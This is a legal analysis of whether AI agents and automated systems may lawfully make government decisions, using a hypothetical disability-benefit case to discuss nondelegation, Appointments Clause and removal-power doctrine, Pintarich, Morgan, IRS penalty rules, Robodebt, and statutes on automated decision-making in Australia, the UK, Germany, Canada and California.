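The ruling gives less support to an arrangement in which the AI agent acts unless a person stops it. Under the FCC's rules, the published contribution rate is "deemed approved" after 14 days, and the challengers said this let the company's projections take effect through the FCC's silence. The Court disagreed because the FCC had already reviewed the projections, set the rate and published it. The 14 days were only the FCC's last chance to revise the rate. By contrast, if a disability payment ends ten days after an AI agent proposes stopping it,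 simply because no official objected, nobody at the agency has approved the decision.

The rule may not apply if the agency builds and runs the AI agent itself, because there may then be no private party whose judgment the rule could restrict. A bulk approval that complies with the rule may still be unlawful on other grounds. In the telephone case, for example, the D.C. Circuit based its warning against rubber-stamping on its reading of statutes, not on this part of the Constitution.

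### The horseracing cases

Three days after deciding *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court sent three horseracing cases back to the appeals courts for reconsideration. A 2020 statute empowered a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) oversees the Authority and, since a 2022 amendment, can repeal or change its rules. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits agree that the amendment made the Authority's rule-writing power constitutional, but they disagree about whether its enforcement power is constitutional.

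The Sixth Circuit's *State of Oklahoma v. United States* (2025) upheld the statute because the FTC has the final say. An administrative law judge, and then the FTC, can review any penalty the Authority imposes. The FTC could also issue a rule requiring the Authority to ask permission before taking enforcement action. The plaintiffs brought a facial challenge, so they had to show that the statute was invalid in all circumstances.

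In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion. Judge Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, wrote that the Authority can investigate, search, fine and sue without the FTC's approval, and that later review does not make it subordinate. A fine takes effect immediately unless someone grants a stay, and a horse owner may settle before any official reviews the case. He compared the scheme to a city that lets private car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers. In his view, the enthusiasts would be enforcing the law even if the police department reviewed the fines. In *Consumers' Research*, by contrast, the private company's figures had no effect until the FCC acted.

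The Eighth Circuit had not yet issued a new decision in the third case when the Fifth Circuit ruled. Parties in the other two cases have asked the Supreme Court for review, and the federal government is among those seeking review of the Fifth Circuit's decision. The Congressional Research Service reported that the petitions were still pending in September 2026.

If the vendor's AI agent ended the warehouse worker's payment by itself, the Fifth Circuit's reasoning suggests that a right to appeal afterwards would not fix the constitutional problem, because some recipients will never appeal, just as some horse owners settle. The agency would cite the Sixth Circuit's decision, but it would be of limited help, because the worker would be challenging one actual termination and would not need to show that the whole scheme was invalid.

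The agency's better argument is that it keeps power over its vendor. Congress named the Authority in the statute, so the FTC can't replace it. Duncan contrasted this with securities regulation, where the SEC can enforce the rules itself and can withdraw recognition from the private body that helps it. Like the SEC, the benefits agency could take cases back from the AI agent or cancel the vendor's contract. Neither court had to decide whether such control can make up for the lack of approval before each decision.

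### Officers and the Appointments Clause

The Constitution's Appointments Clause controls who may become an officer of the United States. An officer is someone who holds a continuing position established by law and exercises "significant authority" under federal law. The President normally appoints officers with the Senate's consent, although Congress may let the President alone, a court or the head of a department appoint "inferior" officers. Ordinary employees need no such appointment. The clause is meant to keep officers accountable to elected officials, and through them to voters.

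*Lucia v. SEC* (2018) concerned an administrative law judge at the SEC who had fined an investment adviser, Raymond Lucia, and barred him from the industry. SEC staff had chosen the judge. The Supreme Court held that the SEC's judges were officers because they held continuing posts and had considerable discretion in taking testimony, ruling on evidence and issuing decisions. A judge's decision became final if the commissioners chose not to review it. Because the commissioners should have appointed the judge themselves, Lucia was entitled to a new hearing before a different, properly appointed official. The Court declined to define "significant authority" more precisely.

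*United States v. Arthrex* (2021) concerned administrative patent judges, whom the Secretary of Commerce had appointed as inferior officers. They could cancel a patent, and no superior appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate could overturn the decision. The Court held that inferior officers could not have such unreviewable power, and it solved the problem by letting the director of the Patent and Trademark Office review their decisions. The director must have this power but need not review every case.

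Read literally, the Appointments Clause does not apply to AI agents, because it governs people who hold offices and software holds none. Oddly, that reading would have let the SEC avoid the problem in *Lucia* by replacing its judges with software, which would have exercised the same authority with less accountability. A court that followed the clause's purpose would probably look for the people whose authority the software is exercising.

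If that person is a director whom the President properly appointed, the Appointments Clause causes no difficulty. But someone lower in the agency may hold the real authority. A caseworker who decides one file at a time is probably an employee rather than an officer. A technician who writes the instructions for all 200,000 files may have more influence over disability payments than any caseworker had, yet may hold no office. Coglianese and Lehr anticipated part of this concern when they suggested that courts might examine a system more closely if only low-level staff had chosen its objectives. They were adapting a proposal about judicial deference, and no court in the cases described here has applied the Appointments Clause to people who configure software. The agency can reduce the risk by having the director personally approve the instructions and any later changes.

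The patent judges in *Arthrex* had valid appointments as inferior officers. The case established how much supervision such officers need, and it gives no support for letting someone without an appointment exercise an officer's authority. Despite this difference, an agency might also cite *Arthrex* to argue that the director needs only the ability to reverse the AI agent's decisions and need not approve each one in advance, which would be a much lighter burden than the one in *Consumers' Research*.

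Whether the Appointments Clause covers the vendor's staff depends on whether nominally private people can be officers because of the power they exercise, a question that also arose in the horseracing litigation. An amicus brief described on the Reason Foundation's *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* page argued that the Authority's members are officers for that reason. The Fifth Circuit rejected the Appointments Clause claim because the Authority is not a government entity. It relied on a Supreme Court precedent under which the factors include whether the government created a corporation and permanently appoints most of its directors. Berry (2026) was still arguing the opposite view that December in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. If that view prevailed,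 vendor engineers who continually set the standard for ending federal benefits might need federal appointments. Even then, the test would apply to people and would not make the software an officer.

### Presidential control

The chain of accountability requires both a valid appointment and the President's ability to supervise the people who carry out federal law. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court let Congress protect the heads of some independent commissions from dismissal without good cause. The Court overruled that decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), which concerned an FTC commissioner whom President Trump had removed. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the six-justice majority reasoned that executive officers are subject to the President's supervision, including removal.

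The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* predicts that the decision will extend to other commissions that exercise executive power, such as by issuing binding regulations or adjudicating claims. The Federal Reserve is an exception for now. In a second case, described in the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, the Court did not let Trump remove a member of the Federal Reserve's board.

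Opponents of autonomous AI agents can draw a new argument by analogy from *Slaughter*. The President can dismiss the director of the benefits agency but not a vendor's engineer, and the power to remove officials has little effect when software makes the decisions. If nobody in the executive branch can inspect or correct the system that ends payments, the President may supervise those decisions in name only. The argument is much weaker if the director controls the AI agent's instructions and can reverse its decisions.

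In that case, however, AI could make presidential control much stronger than ever. A president who wanted fewer people on disability benefits would once have needed thousands of caseworkers to apply a stricter approach, and some of them would have objected, delayed or read the files differently. One change to an AI agent's instructions could affect all 200,000 recipients by the next morning. *Slaughter* also removes the job protection that might have let the head of an independent commission refuse to make such a change.

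Supporters of a strong presidency could welcome this, since voters would know whom to blame. But it also removes the informal check that came from needing many people to cooperate, and the three constitutional limits do little to replace it. The instruction could satisfy all three, because Congress had supplied a principle, no private party had the final say, and a properly appointed director had signed the change.

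The statute would still limit what the director could order. An instruction to end payments to people who cannot work would be unlawful, no matter who asked for it. A ruling about removal also does not settle whether a president may dictate the result in an individual case. If the warehouse worker suspected this had happened, the most useful evidence would be a dated record of each change to the AI agent's instructions and which official ordered it.

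## Whether a decision exists when no person made up their mind

A power can be validly granted without anyone having used it. If a legal decision requires a person to reach a conclusion, the warehouse worker's letter may describe a decision that nobody made.

### A tax letter that nobody had read

The Federal Court of Australia faced this problem, with much simpler software, in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office billed him A$1,156,787.72, including about A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked it to waive the interest. The statute allowed this if the tax commissioner was "satisfied" of certain things, for example that special circumstances made a waiver fair. The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer with authority to grant waivers.

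The two men understood their phone call differently. Pintarich recalled hearing that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with", and he asked for that in writing to show his bank. Celantano's note recorded that Pintarich had to pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest.

Celantano then typed details into a template, and the office's computer system produced and sent a letter that he did not read. In the letter, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, including estimated interest. That was only slightly more than the tax alone. Relying on the letter, the bank lent Pintarich the money, and he paid on time. The office later told him the letter was a mistake and he still owed $361,222.47. In May 2016 it waived part of the interest. Pintarich argued that it had already used its power to waive the interest in December 2014, so it could not decide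 the matter again.

All three appeal judges read the letter as Pintarich had, as an offer to settle the whole debt, but he lost by two votes to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. Celantano had reached a conclusion about when Pintarich could pay, but not about the interest, and he wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive so much. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair and might make official letters less reliable, but they thought such a case was "unlikely to arise very often".

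The majority took their two-part test from a refugee case in which a tribunal member had signed a decision hours before new submissions arrived. Nobody doubted that the member had made up his mind, so the only issue was when his decision became final. In dissent, Justice Kerr objected to using the test for a different question. He would have asked whether the conduct was part of the agency's normal practice and whether people outside the agency would understand it as a decision. He compared Celantano's letter to one that an official dictates and then signs without noticing a typing error. Such a letter is still a decision, just as a court order that doesn't express what the judge intended still binds people unless someone corrects it.

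Kerr worried that agencies could disown their letters by pointing to what their officers had privately thought. The tax office was already doing this selectively, standing by the letter's payment date but rejecting what it said about interest. The bank might also have lent money because of the letter. Kerr doubted that such cases would stay rare, because government departments already used automated systems for bulk decisions.

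Kerr's prediction looks better than the majority's now that software can write thousands of individual letters a day. The majority's test would let an agency disown any letter that no official had considered. The test does prevent a software error from permanently giving away public money, but an agency could also deal with errors through a correction procedure, without claiming that it had never made a decision.

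Even Kerr's reasoning does not clearly cover an AI agent that acts alone. He relied on the fact that an authorised officer had discussed the case with the taxpayer and had deliberately created the letter. He also accepted that some acts do not amount to even an apparent decision, such as a tax demand issued by a dog catcher. But he wrote that decision-making can now happen "independently of human mental input" and that the legal idea of a decision must account for this.

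### Reactions to Pintarich

In October 2018 the High Court of Australia refused to hear a further appeal, which it said had insufficient prospects of success. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, called this a missed opportunity and argued that people harmed by automated errors may have few ways to seek redress if legal doctrine does not change. A senior tax official told senators that the tax office would take steps to make its computer-generated letters reliable, but that assurance did not change the law.

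Pintarich also tried to argue that the letter was a contract, or that the office could not go back on a promise he had relied on. He raised these arguments too late for the court to consider them, so the case does not rule them out for someone else who relies on a machine-generated letter.

In the speech *Lessons from Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, Justice Perry (2025), a member of the same court, reached a conclusion close to the majority's without discussing the case. In Perry's view, generative AI can imitate the use of a discretion and produce reasons that look convincing, but this is "smoke and mirrors". If a machine purported to exercise a discretion that a statute gave to a federal officer, the result would probably be invalid. Perry also argues that AI cannot think or reason, but the legal conclusion does not have to depend on that, because the statute gave the discretion to the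 officer, however capable the machine is.

Legislatures can avoid the problem by providing that a computer's output counts as an official's decision. Perry worries that they may go further and remove discretion from statutes to make automation easier.

### "The one who decides must hear"

A similar question arose in the United States after the Secretary of Agriculture set maximum fees in 1933 for the agencies that bought and sold animals at the Kansas City stockyards. The statute required a "full hearing". The agencies said the Secretary had neither heard nor read any of the evidence or arguments and knew about the case only from talking to his staff. An acting secretary had heard the oral argument but took no responsibility for the order.

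In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an order made in this way would not satisfy the statute. Chief Justice Hughes wrote, "The one who decides must hear." An examiner could take the evidence, and subordinates could sift and analyse it, but the Secretary had to consider the evidence that justified the findings. By analogy, an AI agent could summarise a file for the director, but the director could not sign the result without considering any of the evidence.

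The Court distinguished this kind of trial-like proceeding from ordinary administration, so the rule would help the warehouse worker only if the law entitled the worker to a comparable hearing.

An official's duty to consider the evidence is also hard to enforce, because the people affected can rarely question the official about it. The Morgan case returned to the Supreme Court several times, and at one stage the trial court let the market agencies question the Secretary about how closely he had studied the record and what he had discussed with subordinates. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court held that this questioning was improper, because courts and administrative agencies should respect each other's independence.

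The *Morgan* rule protects an official who signs an AI agent's drafts without much thought, but it offers much less protection when the AI agent acts alone. If the agency's access records showed that nobody had opened the file, the worker would not need to ask what any official was thinking. None of the *Morgan* rulings deals with that kind of evidence, but using it seems less intrusive than questioning a cabinet secretary.

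In *Pintarich*, by contrast, the agency relied on its officer's thoughts to avoid being bound by its own letter. A legal system that combined the two approaches would let agencies keep their officials' thinking private when it might embarrass them and reveal it when it helped.

### Always following the machine

Suppose the director opens every file but always does what the AI agent recommends. A person now makes each decision, but British and Australian courts could still find it unlawful because the director has "fettered" a discretion, as a public body does when it applies a policy too rigidly. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), a department refused grants for any item costing less than £25. The company had spent millions of pounds on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords allowed the policy, provided that officials were ready to listen to anyone with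 something new to say.

Celantano's mistake about his authority shows how easily an official can treat a policy as binding. He thought he couldn't waive more than $75,000 because an internal policy set that limit for officers at his level, although his legal authority had no limit. The case was not decided on fettering, but an officer who refused a larger waiver only because of the policy could have been challenged on that ground.

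The rule matters only where the official has a choice. If a statute ended disability payments automatically at age 67, software that applied the age limit would not fetter any discretion. The invented statute allows but does not require the director to end a payment when satisfied that the recipient can work. The director could reasonably wait if, say, the warehouse worker could manage a desk job now but was due to have back surgery next month. An instruction to accept every recommendation would rule out that choice. So would software with no way to reject a recommendation or to add facts that its designers had not expected.

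An official who agrees with the machine 99 times out of 100 has not necessarily fettered their discretion. The recommendations may be good, and what matters is whether the official would have listened to a reason to depart from them. Perry warns that people tend to defer to computers, and wants human decision-makers to bring an independent mind to the issues and question the data the machine provides.

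An agency could fairly reply that an AI agent is not a rigid policy, because it can take account of surgery dates and other unusual facts. But if the director has agreed in advance to accept whatever the AI agent concludes, the decision is the AI agent's. This resembles the problem in *Lavender*, where the housing minister had in effect let the agriculture minister decide.

### Tax penalties that need no supervisor

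US tax law addresses unusually directly when a machine's output needs a person's approval. Under section 6751(b) of the tax code, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) may not assess a penalty unless the immediate supervisor of the individual who made the "initial determination", or a designated higher official, has personally approved it in writing. The section exempts penalties for filing or paying late and for underpaying estimated tax, which *When Is A Penalty Automatically Calculated Through Electronic Means?*, a post on the tax blog Procedurally Taxing, calls "mechanical and automatic". It also exempts "any other penalty automatically calculated through electronic means".

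That last exemption has become very important. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *2025 Purple Book* (2024), a set of reform proposals from the office that represents taxpayers within the IRS, reports that the IRS imposes penalties electronically in a large majority of cases.

The main ruling is *Walquist v. Commissioner* (2019). An IRS computer program, with no examiner involved, had added a 20 percent penalty to a married couple's unpaid tax because they had substantially understated what they owed. According to a later ruling published by Tax Notes, the program adds this penalty when the understatement is more than $5,000 or 10 percent of the correct tax, whichever is greater. In reasoning quoted in Current Federal Tax Developments' *Supervisory Review Not Required for Substantial Underpayment Penalty*, the Tax Court held that the exemption applied because mathematics had determined both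 whether the couple owed a penalty and how large it was.

The U.S. Tax Court later applied the exemption to a computer-generated penalty for a company's late return in *ATL & Sons Holdings* (2019). It went further in *Piper Trucking & Leasing v. Commissioner* (2023), a ruling that Camp (2023) called "surprisingly nuanced" in *Lesson From The Tax Court*. The penalty there was for intentionally disregarding a filing requirement, but the program did not investigate anyone's intentions, even though intent sounds like something only a person could judge. According to the text of the ruling in Tax Notes' *No Approval Required for Automatically Calculated Penalty*, the company had not answered an IRS letter, and the program set the penalty without human intervention.

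Under the IRS's *Rules for Supervisory Approval of Penalties* (2024), a penalty is exempt from supervisory approval if an IRS computer program automatically generates the notice that proposes it. The exemption ends if the taxpayer challenges the penalty, or the tax behind it, and an IRS employee considers the challenge before the IRS assesses the penalty or issues a formal notice of deficiency that includes it. In one of the rules' examples, the exemption still applies because the taxpayer asks only for more time and then sends nothing else.

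### A penalty chosen by an AI agent

If the IRS let an AI agent impose penalties for negligence, the agent might read a taxpayer's receipts and emails about a home office and conclude that the taxpayer had been careless. Under the literal terms of the IRS rule, this penalty would not need a supervisor's approval, because an AI agent is a computer program and can generate the notice automatically. The IRS also made a practical argument in answer to a comment on the rule, which was that if no individual made the initial determination, there is no one whose supervisor could approve it.

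The wording of the statute supports the opposite conclusion. Congress exempted penalties that are "calculated", and the word "other" suggests that these penalties should resemble the mechanical ones listed just before. If an AI agent's penalties counted as "calculated" merely because the agent runs on arithmetic, the word would add nothing to "electronic", since all software runs on arithmetic. *Walquist* also relied on a fixed threshold and a fixed rate. Even in *Piper Trucking*, the program did not weigh evidence about what the company had intended.

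A court would not have to accept the IRS's definition. The section expressly lets the Treasury choose which higher officials may approve penalties, but the Treasury can define the exemption only under its general authority to make tax rules. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The better view is that a penalty based on an AI agent's judgment of carelessness falls outside the exemption, although courts have not settled the question.

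A system would be harder to classify if an AI agent decided which bank deposits were income and a conventional program then applied the 20 percent penalty. The final calculation would be just as mathematical as in *Walquist*, but its result would depend on the agent's earlier judgment. A court that looked only at the calculation would miss that judgment, the part a supervisor could usefully have checked.

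Under the rule on challenges, the exemption ends when an IRS employee considers the taxpayer's objection. If an AI agent answered the objections too, a disputed penalty might never reach a supervisor. The IRS says its policy is to give taxpayers' evidence full and fair consideration, but the rule does not require a person to do it.

If the exemption did not apply, an IRS employee could examine and adopt the AI agent's proposal, and that employee's supervisor could then approve the penalty. This would take more staff time but would solve the problem of the missing individual.

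### No decision, an invalid decision or a valid one

A fault in the process could lead to very different results for the warehouse worker, depending on how a court classified the letter. The effects vary by statute and country.

| Legal status of the letter | The payment in the meantime | What the worker can do | What the agency can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decision | It never ended in law, even if the money stopped | Claim the missed payments, though a tribunal that only hears appeals against "decisions" may refuse the case | Decide for the first time |
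| An invalid decision | It may stay stopped until a court sets the decision aside | Ask a court to review its legality | Decide again, perhaps with the same result |
| A valid decision open to appeal | It normally stops unless the law keeps it going during the appeal | Appeal within the time limit, often on the facts as well as the law | Defend the decision |

A ruling that there was no decision could later hurt the worker, even though it seems to help at first. The same rule defeated Pintarich, because his letter was in his favour. If an AI agent wrote to the worker next month to restore the payments, the agency could take that letter back by arguing that it was not a decision either.

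An invalid decision can have practical effects for a long time. Kerr noted that many apparent decisions operate until a court sets them aside, although in some circumstances an agency may treat its own invalid decision as having no legal effect and decide again. The tax office did not argue that Pintarich's letter was an invalid decision. It won on the ground that there was no decision, so it didn't have to identify a legal error that made the letter invalid.

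Robodebt was an Australian scheme that automatically estimated how much welfare recipients had been overpaid. The court case about it concerned the quality of the evidence. iTnews' *Federal Court bins Robodebt’s defective algorithm* reported that Justice Davies found the government "could not have been satisfied" that the person owed the alleged amount. A human signature would not have fixed this problem, because the estimate did not support the conclusion. The worker could make a similar argument if the AI agent had relied only on a clinic note about lifting boxes.

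Winning on procedure may also bring only temporary relief. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court held the livestock order void because the agencies had not received a full hearing. By then, a court was holding more than half a million dollars in disputed fees. The Secretary reopened the case and set the same fees for the same period, and in 1941 the Supreme Court upheld the new order.

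The worker should therefore appeal within the time limit while also arguing that no decision exists. If the worker relied only on that argument and lost, the deadline for an appeal might already have passed.

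## Statutes that let a machine decide, and statutes that require a person

A legislature can settle many of these disputes in advance by stating whether a computer may make a particular decision. Several have done so, mostly with a view to software that applied fixed rules to many similar cases. A smaller and newer group of laws reserves a decision or a professional role for people.

### Australia and the United Kingdom

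Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act dates from 2001, according to the Law Society Journal's *Computer says no*. It lets the minister arrange to use computer programs, under the minister's control, wherever the migration laws it covers let the minister make a decision or exercise a power. Whatever a program decides under that arrangement counts in law as the minister's own decision. Lawyers call this a deeming provision, because courts must treat the minister as having decided even if the minister has never heard of the applicant.

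Deeming removes two problems. Nobody has to prove that the minister validly passed the power to something else, and it no longer matters that no person reached a conclusion, which defeated the taxpayer in *Pintarich*. In 2012 a senator asked what authority the immigration department had for SkillSelect, a system that invites skilled workers to apply for visas. The department replied in *Question Taken on Notice* (Parliament of Australia, 2012) that the minister's power to issue invitations came from the migration laws that section 495A covers. The section has no exception for powers that call for judgment.

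Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 has almost the same wording for welfare payments, with the head of the department ("the Secretary") in place of the minister. A recipient can generally appeal a computer's decision as if the Secretary had made it personally.

Migration law also lets the minister replace a computer's decision with one that is better for the applicant if the program was not functioning correctly (section 495B). This suits software that applies a formula, because someone can work out the right answer and compare it with the program's. It suits an AI agent less well, because an agent that relied on the wrong doctor's opinion may have been functioning exactly as its developer intended.

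Section 2 of the UK's Social Security Act 1998, headed *Use of computers*, allows benefit decisions to be made by an officer acting under the Secretary of State's authority or by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". It does not deem the computer's decision to be a person's, and the officer need not look at individual cases. The section covers war pensions and decisions under a list of benefits laws.

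Under section 2, a computer that a service provider runs may make a decision only if the provider itself could have made it. A department therefore can't use the section to give a software vendor a power that the vendor could not otherwise hold. Whether an AI agent may make a decision could then depend on whether civil servants or the vendor's staff operate it.

An agency can choose to limit computers to decisions in the claimant's favour, though neither country's provisions require it. Social Security Scotland's *Automated decision making* explains that the agency's computer automatically awards a winter heating payment to anyone who meets the criteria. People the computer passes over can apply manually, and a case worker handles the application. Mistaken awards may cost the agency money, but nobody permanently loses a payment because of the software alone.

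### Germany and Canada

Germany's general rule is much narrower. Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an agency may issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if another legal provision allows it and the agency has neither discretion nor a margin of judgment in the matter.

German law distinguishes discretion from a margin of judgment. Discretion concerns what to do once the facts are clear, such as whether to order the demolition of an illegal building or accept alterations to it. A margin of judgment concerns whether the facts meet an imprecise test. It exists only in limited areas, such as exam marking, where courts largely accept the agency's assessment. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, write that technology lets civil servants concentrate on atypical cases and on tasks that need human judgment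 and empathy. Section 35a makes part of that division of labour a legal requirement, but it does not restrict software that only drafts a decision for an official.

Canada ties human involvement to the likely impact of a decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* is a government policy that binds federal departments, so it can't give a department a power that the department's own statute withholds. It requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before using an automated system. The assessment is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risks and 41 about measures to reduce them, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

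The score places the system at a level from 1 (little impact) to 4 (very high impact). At levels 1 and 2, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels 3 and 4, people must intervene at specific points and a person must make the final decision. Outside experts or other qualified reviewers must examine any system above level 1, under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. Some systems also need approval from the department's deputy head or the Treasury Board, according to the law firm Osler's *Government of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

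The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that these duties apply even where an officer makes the final decision, so a department cannot avoid them by having an officer sign off. A more obvious weakness is that departments answer the questionnaire about their own systems, although publication lets outsiders check the answers. Departments must also update the answers when a system's functions or scope change, which would be demanding with an AI agent whose vendor keeps changing the model.

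| Law or policy | Who authorises the machine | Decisions covered | Safeguard that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: Migration Act, section 495A | The minister, by making an arrangement | Any decision or power under the covered migration laws | The decision counts as the minister's, who may substitute a better one after a malfunction |
| Australia: Social Security (Administration) Act, section 6A | The Secretary, by making an arrangement | Any decision the Secretary may make under social security law | The decision counts as the Secretary's, so the usual appeals apply |
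| UK: Social Security Act 1998, section 2 | Parliament, in the section itself | The Secretary of State's decisions under listed benefits laws and on war pensions | An officer, or sometimes a contractor, is responsible for the computer's operation |
| Germany: Administrative Procedure Act, section 35a | A separate legal provision | Decisions with no discretion or margin of judgment | Officials keep all other decisions |
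| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | The department, within its existing powers and after an assessment | Federal administrative decisions, whether software makes them or assists | A person makes the final decision at levels 3 and 4 |

### Robodebt

Permission to use a computer does not make the computer's method lawful. Section 6A was already in force when the Australian government began Robodebt, and the scheme was still unlawful.

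Payments to jobseekers and students depended on their earnings each fortnight, but the tax office held annual totals. From 2015, the welfare department used software to compare the two records. When the records differed, the department wrote to recipients asking them to confirm or correct the figures, often for years long past. If someone didn't reply or no longer had the payslips, the software spread the annual income evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

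Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half. The annual total of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, but that average is not evidence of what the person earned in any particular fortnight. The software would treat the person as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits, when they had earned nothing, and demand repayment of money they were entitled to.

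Staff had previously looked into about 20,000 discrepancies a year, but by late 2016 the system was sending roughly that many letters a week. The government used averaged income to claim more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors. Deanna Amato, who worked in local government, learned that she supposedly owed A$2,754 when the government took her tax refund. After it obtained her actual pay records, it put the debt at A$1.48.

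The government conceded Amato's case in November 2019, which led to the ruling that it could not have been satisfied that she owed the money. It later refunded what it had collected and cancelled the remaining debts. It also settled one class action for A$112 million and agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million to settle a second. Parliament was still legislating on how to handle those payments in September 2026, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026).

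A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the legislation, but the scheme went ahead.

Section 6A could make a computer's finding of a debt count as the Secretary's, but it could not improve the evidence for that finding.

A later failure followed a 2022 change to Australian law that let officials choose whether to cancel the payments of jobseekers who repeatedly missed their obligations. The automated system kept cancelling payments without anyone considering that choice. In 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the cancellations, which affected 964 people, were unlawful. An agency allowed to automate decisions under a statute has to check its software again whenever the statute changes.

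### Automating discretion in Australia's disability scheme

In 2026 Australia's parliament authorised much broader automation in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. The bill let computers make "evaluative determinations". According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, the term covers exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgment and forming a state of mind. The last would include a test like the one requiring the benefits director to be "satisfied" that a recipient can work.

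As introduced, the bill listed provisions of the scheme's main statute that the chief executive could automate. The minister could add any other provision by legislative instrument, which is law that ministers make under powers from parliament. If the provision involved evaluation, the minister had to be satisfied only that adding it was "appropriate".

Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) told senators in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission from the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, that they knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly let computers exercise discretion. Section 495A's broad wording may already permit this for migration decisions, but not expressly. They compared a rule that depends on whether a person's name is on a list of citizens, which software can easily check, with one that depends on whether a citizen is at risk of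 poverty, which requires assessing that person's circumstances.

The government's explanatory memorandum described human oversight of a final decision as an appropriate safeguard. Brennan and colleagues objected that the bill did not require staff to provide this oversight. The chief executive would have to write a standard operating procedure for evaluative automation, but parliament could not veto it. They also noted that every example of automation in the memorandum involved rejecting a claim. They would have banned automated discretion, with a narrow exception where it clearly benefits the person affected.

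Brennan and colleagues argue partly that even sophisticated AI can rarely give a nuanced assessment of an individual. That claim is weaker now that language models can take account of unusual facts in a long medical file, but their objections about oversight don't depend on it. The government also argued that it could not list every provision in advance because it was still designing some of the systems. Brennan and colleagues replied that this was a reason to wait. Their reply is persuasive because parliament can't judge whether a system suits a decision before anyone knows what the system will do.

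The government accepted some changes. In July it agreed that the chief executive must publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). Seven days is hardly enough time to bring a court case before an arrangement starts.

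In August the Senate added protections that seem to reflect the lessons of Robodebt. The agency must tell people why it thinks they owe money, give participants 28 days to respond and explain any decision to recover the debt, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026). Neither of the department's summaries mentions any narrowing of the power to automate evaluative decisions. The Federal Register of Legislation lists the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026) as in force.

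### The framework Australia still lacks

The Royal Commission wanted a single legal framework for automated government decisions in place of scattered provisions. In *Use of automated decision making by government*, the Attorney-General's Department counted 46 provisions in Australian statutes that authorise such decisions. Only some of these include safeguards. The department consulted the public on a framework between November 2024 and January 2025, and published a summary, *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), that August.

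For new provisions, the *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from the OPC, the office that drafts federal bills, advises departments that a system needs express legislative authority if it makes an administrative decision itself. The legislation should normally identify, by position, the person with ultimate responsibility for the decision. A department that wants to automate a discretion or an evaluative judgment should first get advice from the Attorney-General's Department. This drafting guidance does not bind parliament.

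In July 2026 the government assigned the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework, iTnews reported. Another system, an aged care assessment tool compulsory since November 2025, set each person's level of funding, and human assessors could not override it. The health department received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate passed a bill to put assessors' professional judgment first, but the lower house had not yet agreed.

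On 7 September, independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill for a general framework on automated decision-making. Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) argued that the government's eventual fix for aged care covered only "clearly incorrect" results and would not prevent the same problem elsewhere. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would generally prohibit automating discretionary judgments and would require risk assessments, explanations and a human override for high-risk systems. It would also create a public register. OPAX recorded no progress on the bill after the day it was introduced.

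A register would fill a gap in disclosure. When Australia's information commissioner examined the websites of 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions, only four disclosed that they were doing so. A new privacy law duty to disclose some automated decisions begins on 10 December 2026, according to MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision making* (2026). The duty does not determine which decisions a machine may make.

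### Laws that keep a decision or a role for people

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to health plans and insurers that use AI or other software when judging whether treatment is medically necessary. The software must not "deny, delay, or modify health care services" based even partly on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may determine medical necessity, and that person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

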